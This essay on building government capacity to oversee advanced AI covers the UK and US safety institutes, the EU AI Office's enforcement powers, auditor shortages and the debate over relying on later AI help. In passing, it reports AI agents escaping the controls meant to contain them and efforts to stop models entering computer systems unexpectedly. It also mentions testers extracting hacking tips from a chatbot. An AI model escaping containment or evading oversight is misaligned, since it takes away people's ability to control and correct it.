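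The World Bank's figures partly avoid this problem because they start from ratings of many countries, including those that got worse, although they then single out the fastest 20. A similar study of regulators would have to list every agency that governments set out to create in some period, including those they abandoned, and record when each could first do its job. Without such a study, a government planning a new body can do little better than find the closest existing example, check which step delayed it most, and allow plenty of extra time.

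## What governments have built for AI so far

Governments began setting up bodies to test and oversee advanced AI in late 2023, so there are now about three years of evidence on how long setting them up takes. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute that November. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The European Commission, the EU's executive, established its AI Office on 24 January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026).

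| Body | Staff | Money | Power over AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year | None |
| US CAISI | Fewer than the British institute | $11 million in 2026 | None of its own |
| European AI Office | More than 140, with over 40 in its safety unit | Part of the Commission's budget | Can demand information and access to models, order changes and impose fines |

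### Testing without the power to compel

The British institute started quickly because it already had staff. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had created a government taskforce on advanced AI earlier in 2023, and he turned it into the institute. It published its first test results in May 2024. That November, it released a joint report with its American counterpart on an Anthropic model that both had tested before launch. Including the taskforce's work, Britain took about a year to go from almost nothing to useful tests.

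The institute has improved a great deal since then. Its parent department, DSIT (2026), reported in July that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Claude Mythos Preview, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The institute's staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, and they needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

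The AI Security Institute has no regulatory power, so a company that disliked its findings could ignore them. It also depends on companies for information, and they choose what to share. The institute describes its access to developers' methods as privileged, while The New York Times reports that its researchers are not told how the top models are trained. Both may be true if companies explain their safety decisions but withhold the details of training. Andy Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent, and offering the institute's help with evaluations, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which the Prime Minister's Office published on 30 November 2026.

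Funding is less of a problem. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million. The institute pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, and many of its staff turned down offers worth millions from AI companies. A sense of public duty has been enough to recruit about a hundred such people, but it may not be enough to staff a regulator several times that size.

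More staff would not solve every problem either. The institute warned Burnham in a letter that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). So even inspectors who are good at finding faults may be unable to certify that a model is safe.

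CAISI has one-eighth of the British institute's yearly funding, which is worth about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used. CAISI does have support in the White House. FedScoop (2026) reported in January that President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told a House hearing that CAISI could benefit from more resources.

The administration has asked Congress for $28 million for CAISI in 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). With that money, CAISI would lead American testing of commercial AI, including for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and would analyse the most advanced Chinese models. Even with the increase, it would have less than a third of the British institute's current funding. Meanwhile, the House's draft budget would cut the laboratory programmes of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology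 (NIST), from $844 million to $725 million.

CAISI's purpose is also broader than safety. The five focus areas NIST (2026) listed in March include promoting the use of American AI at home and abroad, and tracking competition with China. A small staff that also has to help American companies sell their models will have less time to look for dangers in them.

### The EU set its deadlines before it was ready

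The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024 with its main deadlines already fixed. Bans on a few uses of AI applied from February 2025, and duties for makers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026.

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules require a system to be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, but only in general terms. Technical standards turn these terms into measurable requirements, and a company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The Act also gave member states until August 2025 to name the national authorities that would enforce the rules, and many were late.

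In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the rules could start as late as December 2027, depending on when the standards and the arrangements for checking compliance were ready. Negotiators reached a deal on the wider package in May 2026. According to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Office Gains Supervisory Power Over General-Purpose AI*, the deal also gave member states an extra year, until August 2027, to set up sandboxes, where companies test systems under a regulator's supervision.

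If the standards are not ready until December 2027, they will have taken more than four and a half years instead of the two the Commission allowed. In effect, the legislators fixed a decision date in 2024 without a sound estimate of how long the standards would take. A delay is probably better than enforcing rules when nobody knows how to test for compliance. But it leaves people affected by high-risk systems without the protection the legislators thought they needed, and it disadvantages companies that spent money preparing for the original date.

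For general-purpose models, the EU began building earlier and mostly kept to its timetable. The Commission established the AI Office six months before the Act took effect. Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025) dates the office's official start to August 2025, when companies' duties began. The office could not enforce those duties for the next year.

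That changed on 2 August 2026, two and a half years after the Commission established the office. The Commission can now request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Some duties, however, have been phased in. Companies whose systems were on the market before August had until 2 December to label AI-generated content, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

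The office has few people to use these powers. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports figures the Commission gave to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Most of the staff in the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI says about 35 people work on enforcement. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

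Touzet wants the office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models. If there were six, the office could assign about six people to each, which might be enough to read a company's safety reports closely but probably not to repeat its tests. Outside experts may help. A 60-member scientific panel started work in June 2026, two months before the new powers began, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*.

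### American authority without a public procedure

The United States has no equivalent law, but its government showed in 2026 that it could still stop a model. In June, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the result as licensing in practice.

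These events support the view that, in an emergency, authority is the part of the capacity to decide that can be created most quickly. The government did not need a new statute or agency, since export controls already existed for other purposes. But a licensing agency normally publishes what applicants must show and explains its refusals. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat competing companies alike, or whether they had good grounds for acting against Anthropic.

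The administration's next step was an accord that President Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

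The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The accord contained no dates, but the task force and the companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company should have | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Its own staff team watching over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
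| A contract with an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| A public timetable for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Basic internal standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (an aim only) | January 2027 |

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, one purpose of the controls is to ensure that models do not get into computer systems "in unexpected ways". Hiring an auditor within three months of signing is very fast compared with the EU. But the auditors will start a month before the companies need to have any standards to audit against, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The pledges also remain voluntary, so a company that missed a deadline would not be breaking the law.

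### A shortage of auditors

Six companies can certainly find six firms willing to sign a contract by the end of December, but it is much less clear that they can find enough people who understand how advanced models fail. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the skills to staff a strong system of independent audits. Supporters of such audits are themselves warning about the shortage, since training more people may take longer than is widely understood. A proposal in Massachusetts, for example, would give auditors access to models before release and the power to question companies. Using that access and power takes far more skill than checking whether a company has followed its own paperwork.

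The methods for evaluating AI systems are also immature. Krywko finds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than these methods. An auditor trained on last year's models may therefore need retraining before finishing a first audit.

Two people who run or work for auditing firms have asked for rules on their own trade. Desai (2026), whose company sells AI assessments, says in *Schellman CEO* that the White House accord leaves open who checks the auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible market would protect the public and stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers would gain from rules that favoured established firms, but the problem they describe is real, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

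Financial auditing had the same weakness for a long time. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares future AI auditors to accounting firms and credits three American states with laying the legal groundwork for them. In 1933, Congress began requiring audited accounts from companies that sold shares to the public, but it did not create an independent board to inspect the auditors until 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal. AI auditing need not wait 69 years for independent inspection, but auditors can start work long before anyone can reliably tell whether their work is sound.

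Auditors also need to be credible. According to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI risk. Much of the expertise is in organisations with such ties, because few others studied the subject before it became important. Excluding these organisations would make the shortage worse, but relying on them would give any company with a bad report an easy way to dismiss it.

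### What companies have to disclose

American states have done more than Congress to get information out of AI companies. Winter and Bullock note that California and New York have passed laws requiring leading developers to publish their policies for dealing with catastrophic risks.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, 15 months after the governor vetoed the more demanding SB 1047. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

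New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. New York therefore has about a year to build the body that will receive the reports, while California gave that task to an office that mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. California could start sooner, but its officials may find it harder to interpret a report about a misbehaving model.

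Employees are another source of information, but an uncertain one, as a dispute at OpenAI showed in October 2026. On 9 October the company announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press set out both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages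 about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

These accounts do not settle who was right. Companies have secrets that their staff should not give to outsiders, and METR's work depends on people inside companies talking to it. Under either account, other employees now have a reason to say less to evaluators, so the effect on them could be much the same. California's whistleblower protection might not help, because it covers disclosures to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not to a private evaluator such as METR.

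The EU can demand documents and access to models without relying on an employee to take a risk. But the AI Office still has to know what to ask for, and employees are often the people who could tell it.

### The United Nations panel

Governments have so far agreed internationally on a body to provide shared evidence about AI, but not on one to act on it. In September 2024 a United Nations advisory body recommended an international scientific panel on AI, and member states committed to creating one that month. The General Assembly agreed on the panel's terms in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The panel's first report was due in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva in July 2026.

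That schedule allowed 22 months from proposal to first output. Negotiating the terms took 11 months and choosing the members took about six, which left the scientists roughly five months to write the report. The panel on climate change took a similar time, from its founding in 1988 to its first assessment in 1990, but its subject was changing far more slowly. Over a slightly shorter period, from March 2025 to November 2026, METR's time horizon for AI models grew more than twentyfold.

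The panel can summarise evidence but cannot tell governments what to do, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI. Those limits probably made agreement possible, much as the seismologists of the 1970s could begin work because their mandate committed nobody to a treaty. American opposition is a more serious handicap, since most leading AI companies are in the United States. Burnham wants governments to agree on a separate AI safety compact when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, and the AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards for them to discuss.

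### The part that is furthest behind

Expertise is arguably the scarcest of the four parts today. The AI Office has about 35 people working on enforcement, CAISI has $11 million, and the six companies that signed the accord are all looking for auditors in the same month. But governments know how to reduce this shortage and have started paying to do so. Britain's institute grew from a small taskforce to more than 100 technical staff in three years. Governments are also getting better information through the state laws and the Commission's new powers, although much of it still depends on what companies choose to share. The EU has authority to act, and the American government found some when it wanted to act.

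Legitimacy is furthest behind. Research on courts suggests that an institution earns lasting support by deciding cases, and hardly any of these bodies can decide one. The British institute and CAISI can only test and advise. The AI Office has been able to enforce its rules for only four months. The most forceful decision so far, the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, came from a department using a power meant for something else, under a framework the public cannot read. If one of these governments had to stop a popular model next year, it could probably find the legal means and enough experts to explain why, but it would have very little record to point to when persuading the company's users, or the opposing party, to accept the decision.

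## Whether the capacity itself could be built later and faster

The lead times of past institutions come from a world without advanced AI. If AI greatly reduces the effort that thinking takes, institutions may also become much quicker to build, and a government that starts today could spend ten years on a job its successors will finish in one. In that case, delaying work on the capacity to decide well could be as safe as delaying the decision itself. Institutions could be built faster because AI supplies the missing expertise or because public alarm supplies the missing political will.

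### The just-in-time strategy

Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar (2026), in *Which questions can't we punt?*, make a detailed case for relying on later AI help, though for research rather than institutions. They argue that researchers who study AI strategy have more open questions than time, and that AI will at some point greatly expand the capacity to answer them. Work done today will then look tiny by comparison, so it is worth doing mainly if it helps somebody before that point or brings the AI help forward. Researchers should therefore start with what people need to know in the meantime, even if other questions matter more in the end.

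Vaintrob and colleagues define the early period as ending a month or two after the world's capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times its present level, to give the new capacity time to produce results. At that level, a year of today's research would take less than four days. They guess that the period will end in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. They published this guess in February 2026, before METR reported that time horizons on software tasks were doubling every 3.6 months, so someone guessing now might choose an earlier date.

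One view reverses the usual burden of proof for questions about the later stages of AI development. On this view, a researcher should assume that such a question can wait unless there is a particular reason to answer it early.

| Subject | Can wait | Worth doing now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker AI that could lead on to later systems |
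| Alignment | Plans for a superintelligence that arrives in a world otherwise like today's | Making early systems safe enough to trust with harder problems |
| Coups | Direct defences against coups that only very strong AI would make possible | Defences against nearer coups, and coalitions that would resist later ones |
| Space | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division | Useful concepts, coalitions and some scoping work |
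| Digital minds | Exactly how companies should respond when a model reports on its own experience | Provisional protections, and working out which decisions would be hard to reverse |

For proposed deals with AI systems, Vaintrob and colleagues suggest asking how likely people are to regret not having built a coalition, and how long building one would take. They also think society can't put off finding out which of its checks and balances stop working once AI is everywhere. Even for the questions they would postpone, they recommend a low-effort first attempt at an answer, in case they have misjudged what can wait.

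### Extending the strategy to institutions

The case about research could also extend to government. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob 2025) describes AI tools that the American government might one day use. Some would test new AI models quickly or monitor for breaches of export controls. Others would look for compromises among many interest groups and check whether a proposed law or deal conflicts with existing statutes.

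Besides replacing experts, tools like these could shorten the bargaining over a founding treaty. The founders of an asteroid authority might have a complete draft charter within a day, with an explanation for each government of how every clause would affect it. AI analysts could fill many of the posts that now take years to recruit for.

Waiting also avoids waste. An agency designed today will hire people for tasks that AI may soon do better and write procedures for kinds of models that may be obsolete before the first important case. It will also cost money every year until it is needed. If all of its lead time shrank a hundredfold, a ten-year project would take about five weeks, and almost no government would have a reason to start early.

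Vaintrob is a leading proponent of leaving research questions to later AI, but thinks governments should start building their own capacity now. *The AI Adoption Gap* holds that "capacity-building for these issues has to happen in advance", because agencies need time to train staff, vet new recruits and update sensitive computer systems. The two positions are consistent if building an institution involves a lot of work that faster thinking does not shorten.

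### The case for waiting until the public notices

Political will might also be much easier to find later. Leicht (2025), in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, expects several years to pass between the wide deployment of AI that can do most human work and the arrival of superintelligence. Leicht argues that policy on superintelligence will become viable only in that interval. Voters will have felt the effects of AI, so politicians will be able to propose measures that match the scale of the problem. Experts will also have a better view of where the technology is going. Leicht thinks that drafting specific policies for superintelligence too early achieved little, because others easily misread the proposals and most turned out not to apply.

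The American response to Sputnik and South Korea's reforms after MERS support the idea that capacity can be built later and faster. Anyone who had campaigned for similar changes a few years before either shock would probably have spent a great deal of effort on something the shock made easy.

Leicht's argument depends on the interval existing, and Leicht says the argument may not apply if an intelligence explosion is rapid. It is therefore weakest in the scenario where governments would have the least time to build the capacity.

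### How much later help should count against early work

In a forum exchange about the post by Vaintrob and colleagues, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that their argument would work if people knew for certain which subjects would later receive more than 100 times as much work. Nobody knows this for certain, and the uncertainty greatly weakens the conclusion.

Suppose there is a probability *p* that AI will do at least 100 times as much work on a subject before anyone needs the answer, and that otherwise there will be no appreciable extra work. In the first case, today's work keeps at most 1% of the value it would have had without later help. In the second it keeps all of it. The expected share is therefore at most

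(1 − *p*) + 0.01*p*.

Early work loses about 50% of its value if there is a 50% chance of later help, about 90% if the chance is 90%, and about 98% if the chance is 99%.

Halving a project's value often won't change what a researcher should do, because their best project on one subject can easily be more than twice as valuable as their best project on another. Ord concludes that timing should be one factor in choosing what to work on, but shouldn't rule a subject out.

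Ord also worked out how to divide effort among subjects, assuming that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of effort adds the same amount of value. A subject with a 50% chance of overwhelming later help should then get half as much work as an equally important one with no such chance, and a subject with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much. With 160 researchers and one subject of each kind, 100 would work on the subject with no chance of such help, 50 on the one with a 50% chance and 10 on the one with a 90% chance. That is far more than the minimal hedge that Vaintrob and colleagues had in mind. Ord acknowledges that some of this result may come from assuming that AI help is all-or-nothing.

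In reply, Cotton-Barratt accepted the arithmetic but objected to treating later help as a simple discount. Early work on a late question matters almost entirely in worlds where AI help does not arrive in time, so one should plan for those worlds. Cotton-Barratt expects them to go worse than the others, but is unsure whether people today have more or less influence over them. It may also be possible to make timely help more likely.

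The value of training civil servants depends on why the help fails to arrive. If it fails because a single AI company races ahead and takes no advice from outsiders, well-trained civil servants might have little influence, and training them would be worth less than the simple discount implies. If it fails because procurement rules kept the best models out of the ministry, those civil servants are most of what the government has, and training them is worth more.

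Cotton-Barratt and Ord also disagreed about how confident anyone can be. Cotton-Barratt thinks probabilities above 90% are often reasonable, because a technological singularity would bring enormous progress in many areas and some goals are far harder to reach than others. For example, people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that humanity would have much more capacity for thinking about space strategy before anyone reached the Moon. Ord thinks few subjects deserve so much confidence, because AI may become good at engineering well before it is good at philosophy, people outside the leading companies may not have access to the best tools, and ideas need time to spread before anyone acts on them.

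The last two of these doubts apply more strongly to institutions than to research. Even an excellent analysis can be useless to a regulator who is not allowed to run the model that produced it, or to a parliament that first sees it a week before the vote.

Another commenter observed that strategy is among the most purely cognitive kinds of work, while other kinds of preparation have inputs that cannot be hurried. The commenter's main example was biological monitoring and defence, and another was coalition building. Deferring preparation with such inherent delays looks risky, because later phases of AI development may move very fast.

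### Which steps AI could shorten

Most of the work of setting up an institution combines thinking with something else.

| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a law or agreeing a treaty | Drafting, legal checks, the search for compromises | Elections, votes and ratification |
| Staffing | Training, screening applicants, much of the analysis itself | Security clearances, and experience of working together |
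| Facilities | Designs, surveys and planning documents | Securing land and permits, and construction |
| Earning trust | Preparing and explaining decisions | Enough real disputes for different groups to see how the body treats them |

The nuclear test-ban treaty is an extreme case of the first row, because none of the nine countries keeping it from entering into force needs more legal analysis.

It is harder to say whether trust could be built faster. Research on courts suggests that people trust older courts more mainly because those courts have had time to decide more cases, and AI might let a new body decide ten times as many in a year. If people judge a body by its record, it could earn their support sooner. But most people will notice only a few of its rulings, and it can't decide disputes that haven't happened yet. AI would probably help a tribunal with a long queue of cases earn trust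 sooner and make almost no difference to one with only a handful.

Suppose an institution takes five years to build, and 40% of that time is cognitive work that AI can do 20 times faster. The two years of cognitive work shrink to 0.1 years, and the other three stay as they were, so the lead time falls to 3.1 years. In general, if a fraction *c* of a lead time *L* goes *s* times faster, what remains is

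*L* × (1 − *c* + *c*/*s*).

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate how much a program speeds up when only part of it can run faster.

| Share that is cognitive work | Years left at 5 times the speed | Years left at 20 times the speed | Years left if the work takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.2 | 4.05 | 4 |
| 40% | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3 |
| 60% | 2.6 | 2.15 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1 |

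If 40% of the work in a five-year project is cognitive, using AI to do that part 20 times faster instead of 5 times faster saves less than four months. Raising the cognitive share from 40% to 60%, with AI at 20 times the speed, saves more than eleven months. The objection that AI will make institutions quick to build therefore depends much more on how much of the work is cognitive than on how much AI speeds that work up. Nobody seems to have measured the cognitive share for any institution. If it were 80%, the objection would be strong, since at 20 times the speed the project would take little more than a year.

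The useful share is smaller than it looks, partly because the formula assumes that the steps happen one after another. Speeding up a step saves no time if a slower one is running alongside it.

The other complication is that some thinking is valuable because of who does it. In *AI tools for strategic awareness*, Forethought, the research group where Vaintrob works, proposed AI systems that would produce scenario plans on demand. A commenter with experience in the field replied that the main benefit of scenario planning often comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future together. A report from an AI would not provide that benefit. If half of the two cognitive years in the example consisted of officials learning their subject, AI could speed up only the other half, and the lead time would be 4.05 years.

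Some of the slow steps could become faster. Legislatures can pass emergency laws in days, and advanced robots might one day speed up construction. Both are reasons to expect shorter lead times during an intelligence explosion than before it. But a government cannot plan on either, and a body created by a rushed vote may have less of the legitimacy it needs.

### When to start if help is coming

The value of starting before the AI arrives depends on the order of the steps. In the five-year example, suppose the AI becomes available 1.5 years from now.

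| Order of steps | Ready if work starts now | Ready if work starts when the AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work, then slow steps | 4.5 years from now | 4.6 years from now |
| Slow steps, then cognitive work | 3.1 years from now | 4.6 years from now |

An early start gains the full year and a half if the slow steps can come first, but only about four weeks if the cognitive work has to come first, because AI could later redo nearly all of that work in a fraction of the time. A government that believes strongly in AI progress should therefore still begin building the capacity now, starting with the steps AI will not speed up and leaving the detailed analysis for later.

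A government can't always start the slow steps now and leave the drafting for later, because parliaments cannot ratify a treaty that nobody has written and voters cannot come to trust a body that doesn't exist. But it can write a short founding text with a narrow first task, so that the slow steps can begin, and leave the detailed rules until better tools are available.

Nobody knows when the AI will arrive, either. A government that starts today and never gets help will finish in five years. One that waits for the AI before starting will finish by then only if the AI arrives within 1.9 years. The earlier curve for an uncertain decision date covers the same range that Vaintrob and colleagues gave for the arrival of AI help. On that curve, the chance of arrival within 1.9 years is about 15%. Recent progress might justify a higher figure, but it would have to be much higher for waiting to be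 the safer plan.

### How quickly governments take up AI

An AI model shortens a government's work only if officials can use it. In April 2025, Vaintrob found that the American federal government was falling behind the private sector in adopting AI. Private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and people in public-sector jobs reported using it less than most Americans did. The Department of Defense accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts. Vaintrob blamed several problems, most of them older than AI: scarce technical staff, old computer systems, slow procurement, heavy legal requirements, and the fact that officials gain little from trying something new and risk a lot if it goes wrong.

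Agencies' use of AI has grown quickly since then. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) analysed the lists of AI uses that agencies have to report.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies reporting | 21 | 41 |
| Small agencies reporting | 0 | 11 |
| Reported uses of AI | 710 | More than 3,600 |

A fivefold rise in two years is fast for a government, although some of it probably reflects clearer instructions about what to report. Where agencies reported how far along their uses were, nearly 60% were still pilots or at an earlier stage, and so not yet part of everyday work. The lists also leave out some intelligence agencies and the Department of Defense, which is the heaviest user.

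Agencies also differ widely from the average. Those with more than 15,000 employees reported 211 uses each in 2025, while those with fewer than 1,000 reported about five. A new AI regulator or treaty secretariat would start out small, with few people to choose, test and maintain AI tools. It would have the advantage of not inheriting old computer systems, but it would face the same purchasing rules as everyone else.

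Those rules are slow by design. Brookings reports that agencies begin drawing up a budget a year and a half before the financial year it covers, so they have to forecast what AI will be able to do by then. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow 32-fold in that year and a half. Even asking the public for feedback on a new tool can require an approval that takes six to nine months.

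Government hiring for AI skills has declined. About 8% of the government's technical job advertisements mentioned AI skills in 2024, up from none in 2016. The number then fell as the Trump administration cut the workforce, and from the start of 2025 the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Brookings also warns that many of the specialists hired just before the cuts were still on probation, which made them easier to dismiss.

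A constant delay matters more as progress speeds up. When time horizons doubled every seven months, an agency using year-old models had tools with a little under a third of the best available horizon. At the newer rate, it has a tenth. An agency could adopt each generation of models as promptly as before and still fall further behind companies that use the latest ones.

Vaintrob suggests preparing emergency teams of AI experts whom a government could borrow in a crisis. A commenter on *The AI Adoption Gap* doubted that outside preparation would save much time, because the government would still have to go through the slow steps of approving the new tools, buying them and training its staff to use them. This objection is weaker for a team that brings its own equipment and already has clearance, but someone has to arrange both before the crisis.

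AI help also won't reach every part of a government at the same time. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* predicts that governments will deploy the most advanced systems in the armed forces, intelligence and policing, while legislatures often lack both access to them and the capacity to use them. AI might then help a ministry act faster without helping parliament check its actions any faster. A government that is counting on AI to build its institutions faster therefore needs to get working tools early to the offices that will need them, including those responsible for oversight.

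### Whether public attention would come in time

Attention makes politicians willing to act without making them able to. Leicht expects the arrival of human-level AI to disrupt politics badly. Large losses of office jobs could push parties towards extreme measures, countries without access to the best systems might feel cornered, and slow bureaucracies could fall further behind. Officials would get warnings on so many subjects at once that they would struggle to tell which mattered. Even if a shock persuaded legislators to act, it might come too late for the state to build the capacity to respond.

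For that reason, Leicht recommends postponing only the detailed policies on superintelligence. In the meantime, people who take AI seriously should, in Leicht's view, help policymakers understand it, partly by taking government jobs. Leicht thinks the political moment has not yet arrived, but still argues for building the capacity while the decision is deferred.

In 2026, after several AI agents escaped the controls meant to contain them, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, said that the issues had gone from theoretical to urgent "in a matter of weeks". Arnold wanted compulsory incident reports and a government able to respond before the next serious incident. The quick agreement on auditors under the White House accord suggests that governments can get promises from companies once a problem is prominent, but it did nothing to relieve the shortage of qualified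 auditors.

International action may depend even more on work done beforehand. An article in Lawfare on the G7, a group of large rich democracies, warns that leaders who do nothing now may have to act under intense time pressure, without the infrastructure or shared trust needed for an effective response. Alarmed governments can meet within days, but they may also become more suspicious of one another, especially if each thinks a rival is about to pull ahead.

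In 2026 Leicht applied similar reasoning to a federal AI bill in Congress. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Leicht argues that implementing the bill would begin to build the federal infrastructure needed to govern AI. For supporters of stricter rules, a serious drawback was that the bill would have stopped states from strengthening their own safety laws. Waiting for a better bill from a different Congress would avoid that, but it would delay building the infrastructure.

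## What can go wrong when capacity is built early

The case for building capacity early assumes that a government can prepare to decide without making any particular decision more likely, and that the preparation does little harm if nobody needs it. Winter and Bullock largely share these assumptions. They expect their programme to cost taxpayers money and companies almost nothing, so they can recommend a measure with only a 5% chance of helping. That reasoning fails if the measure is about as likely to do serious damage.

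The worked example gives a sense of how much risk would outweigh the benefit of building capacity early. Raising *q* from 0.4 to 0.8 was worth 24 to a government that could have chosen now, and 32 to one that could not. Suppose officials might misuse the new capacity, causing a loss of 100. Building it is then worthwhile only if the chance of misuse is below 24% in the first case or 32% in the second. If misuse would cause a loss of 300, the limits fall to 8% and about 11%.

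### A regulator looking for work

A regulator with new powers may look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock accept that this worry is legitimate, and admit that people will disagree about when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. They reply that most of their measures, such as hiring experts and testing models, give an agency no power to forbid anything. They also want elected politicians to supervise the agencies, through Congress and the White House in the United States.

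The point about powers is mostly right. Britain's institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, but it cannot ban any of them. Its findings create pressure to act, which is the purpose of testing if the findings are accurate. Keeping agencies weak would not reliably restrain a government either. The United States had no AI regulator when it used export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

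Political supervision is a weaker safeguard, because the politicians may be the people who want to misuse the powers.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how a contract disagreement led the American government to blacklist Anthropic, one of its suppliers. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in the second.

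On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that the company was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

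Courts in California and Washington reviewed the label under different laws and disagreed. In August the California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The government had given only a four-page memo as its written justification, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A month later, the Washington appeals court upheld the parallel label two to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to prevent it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

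Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

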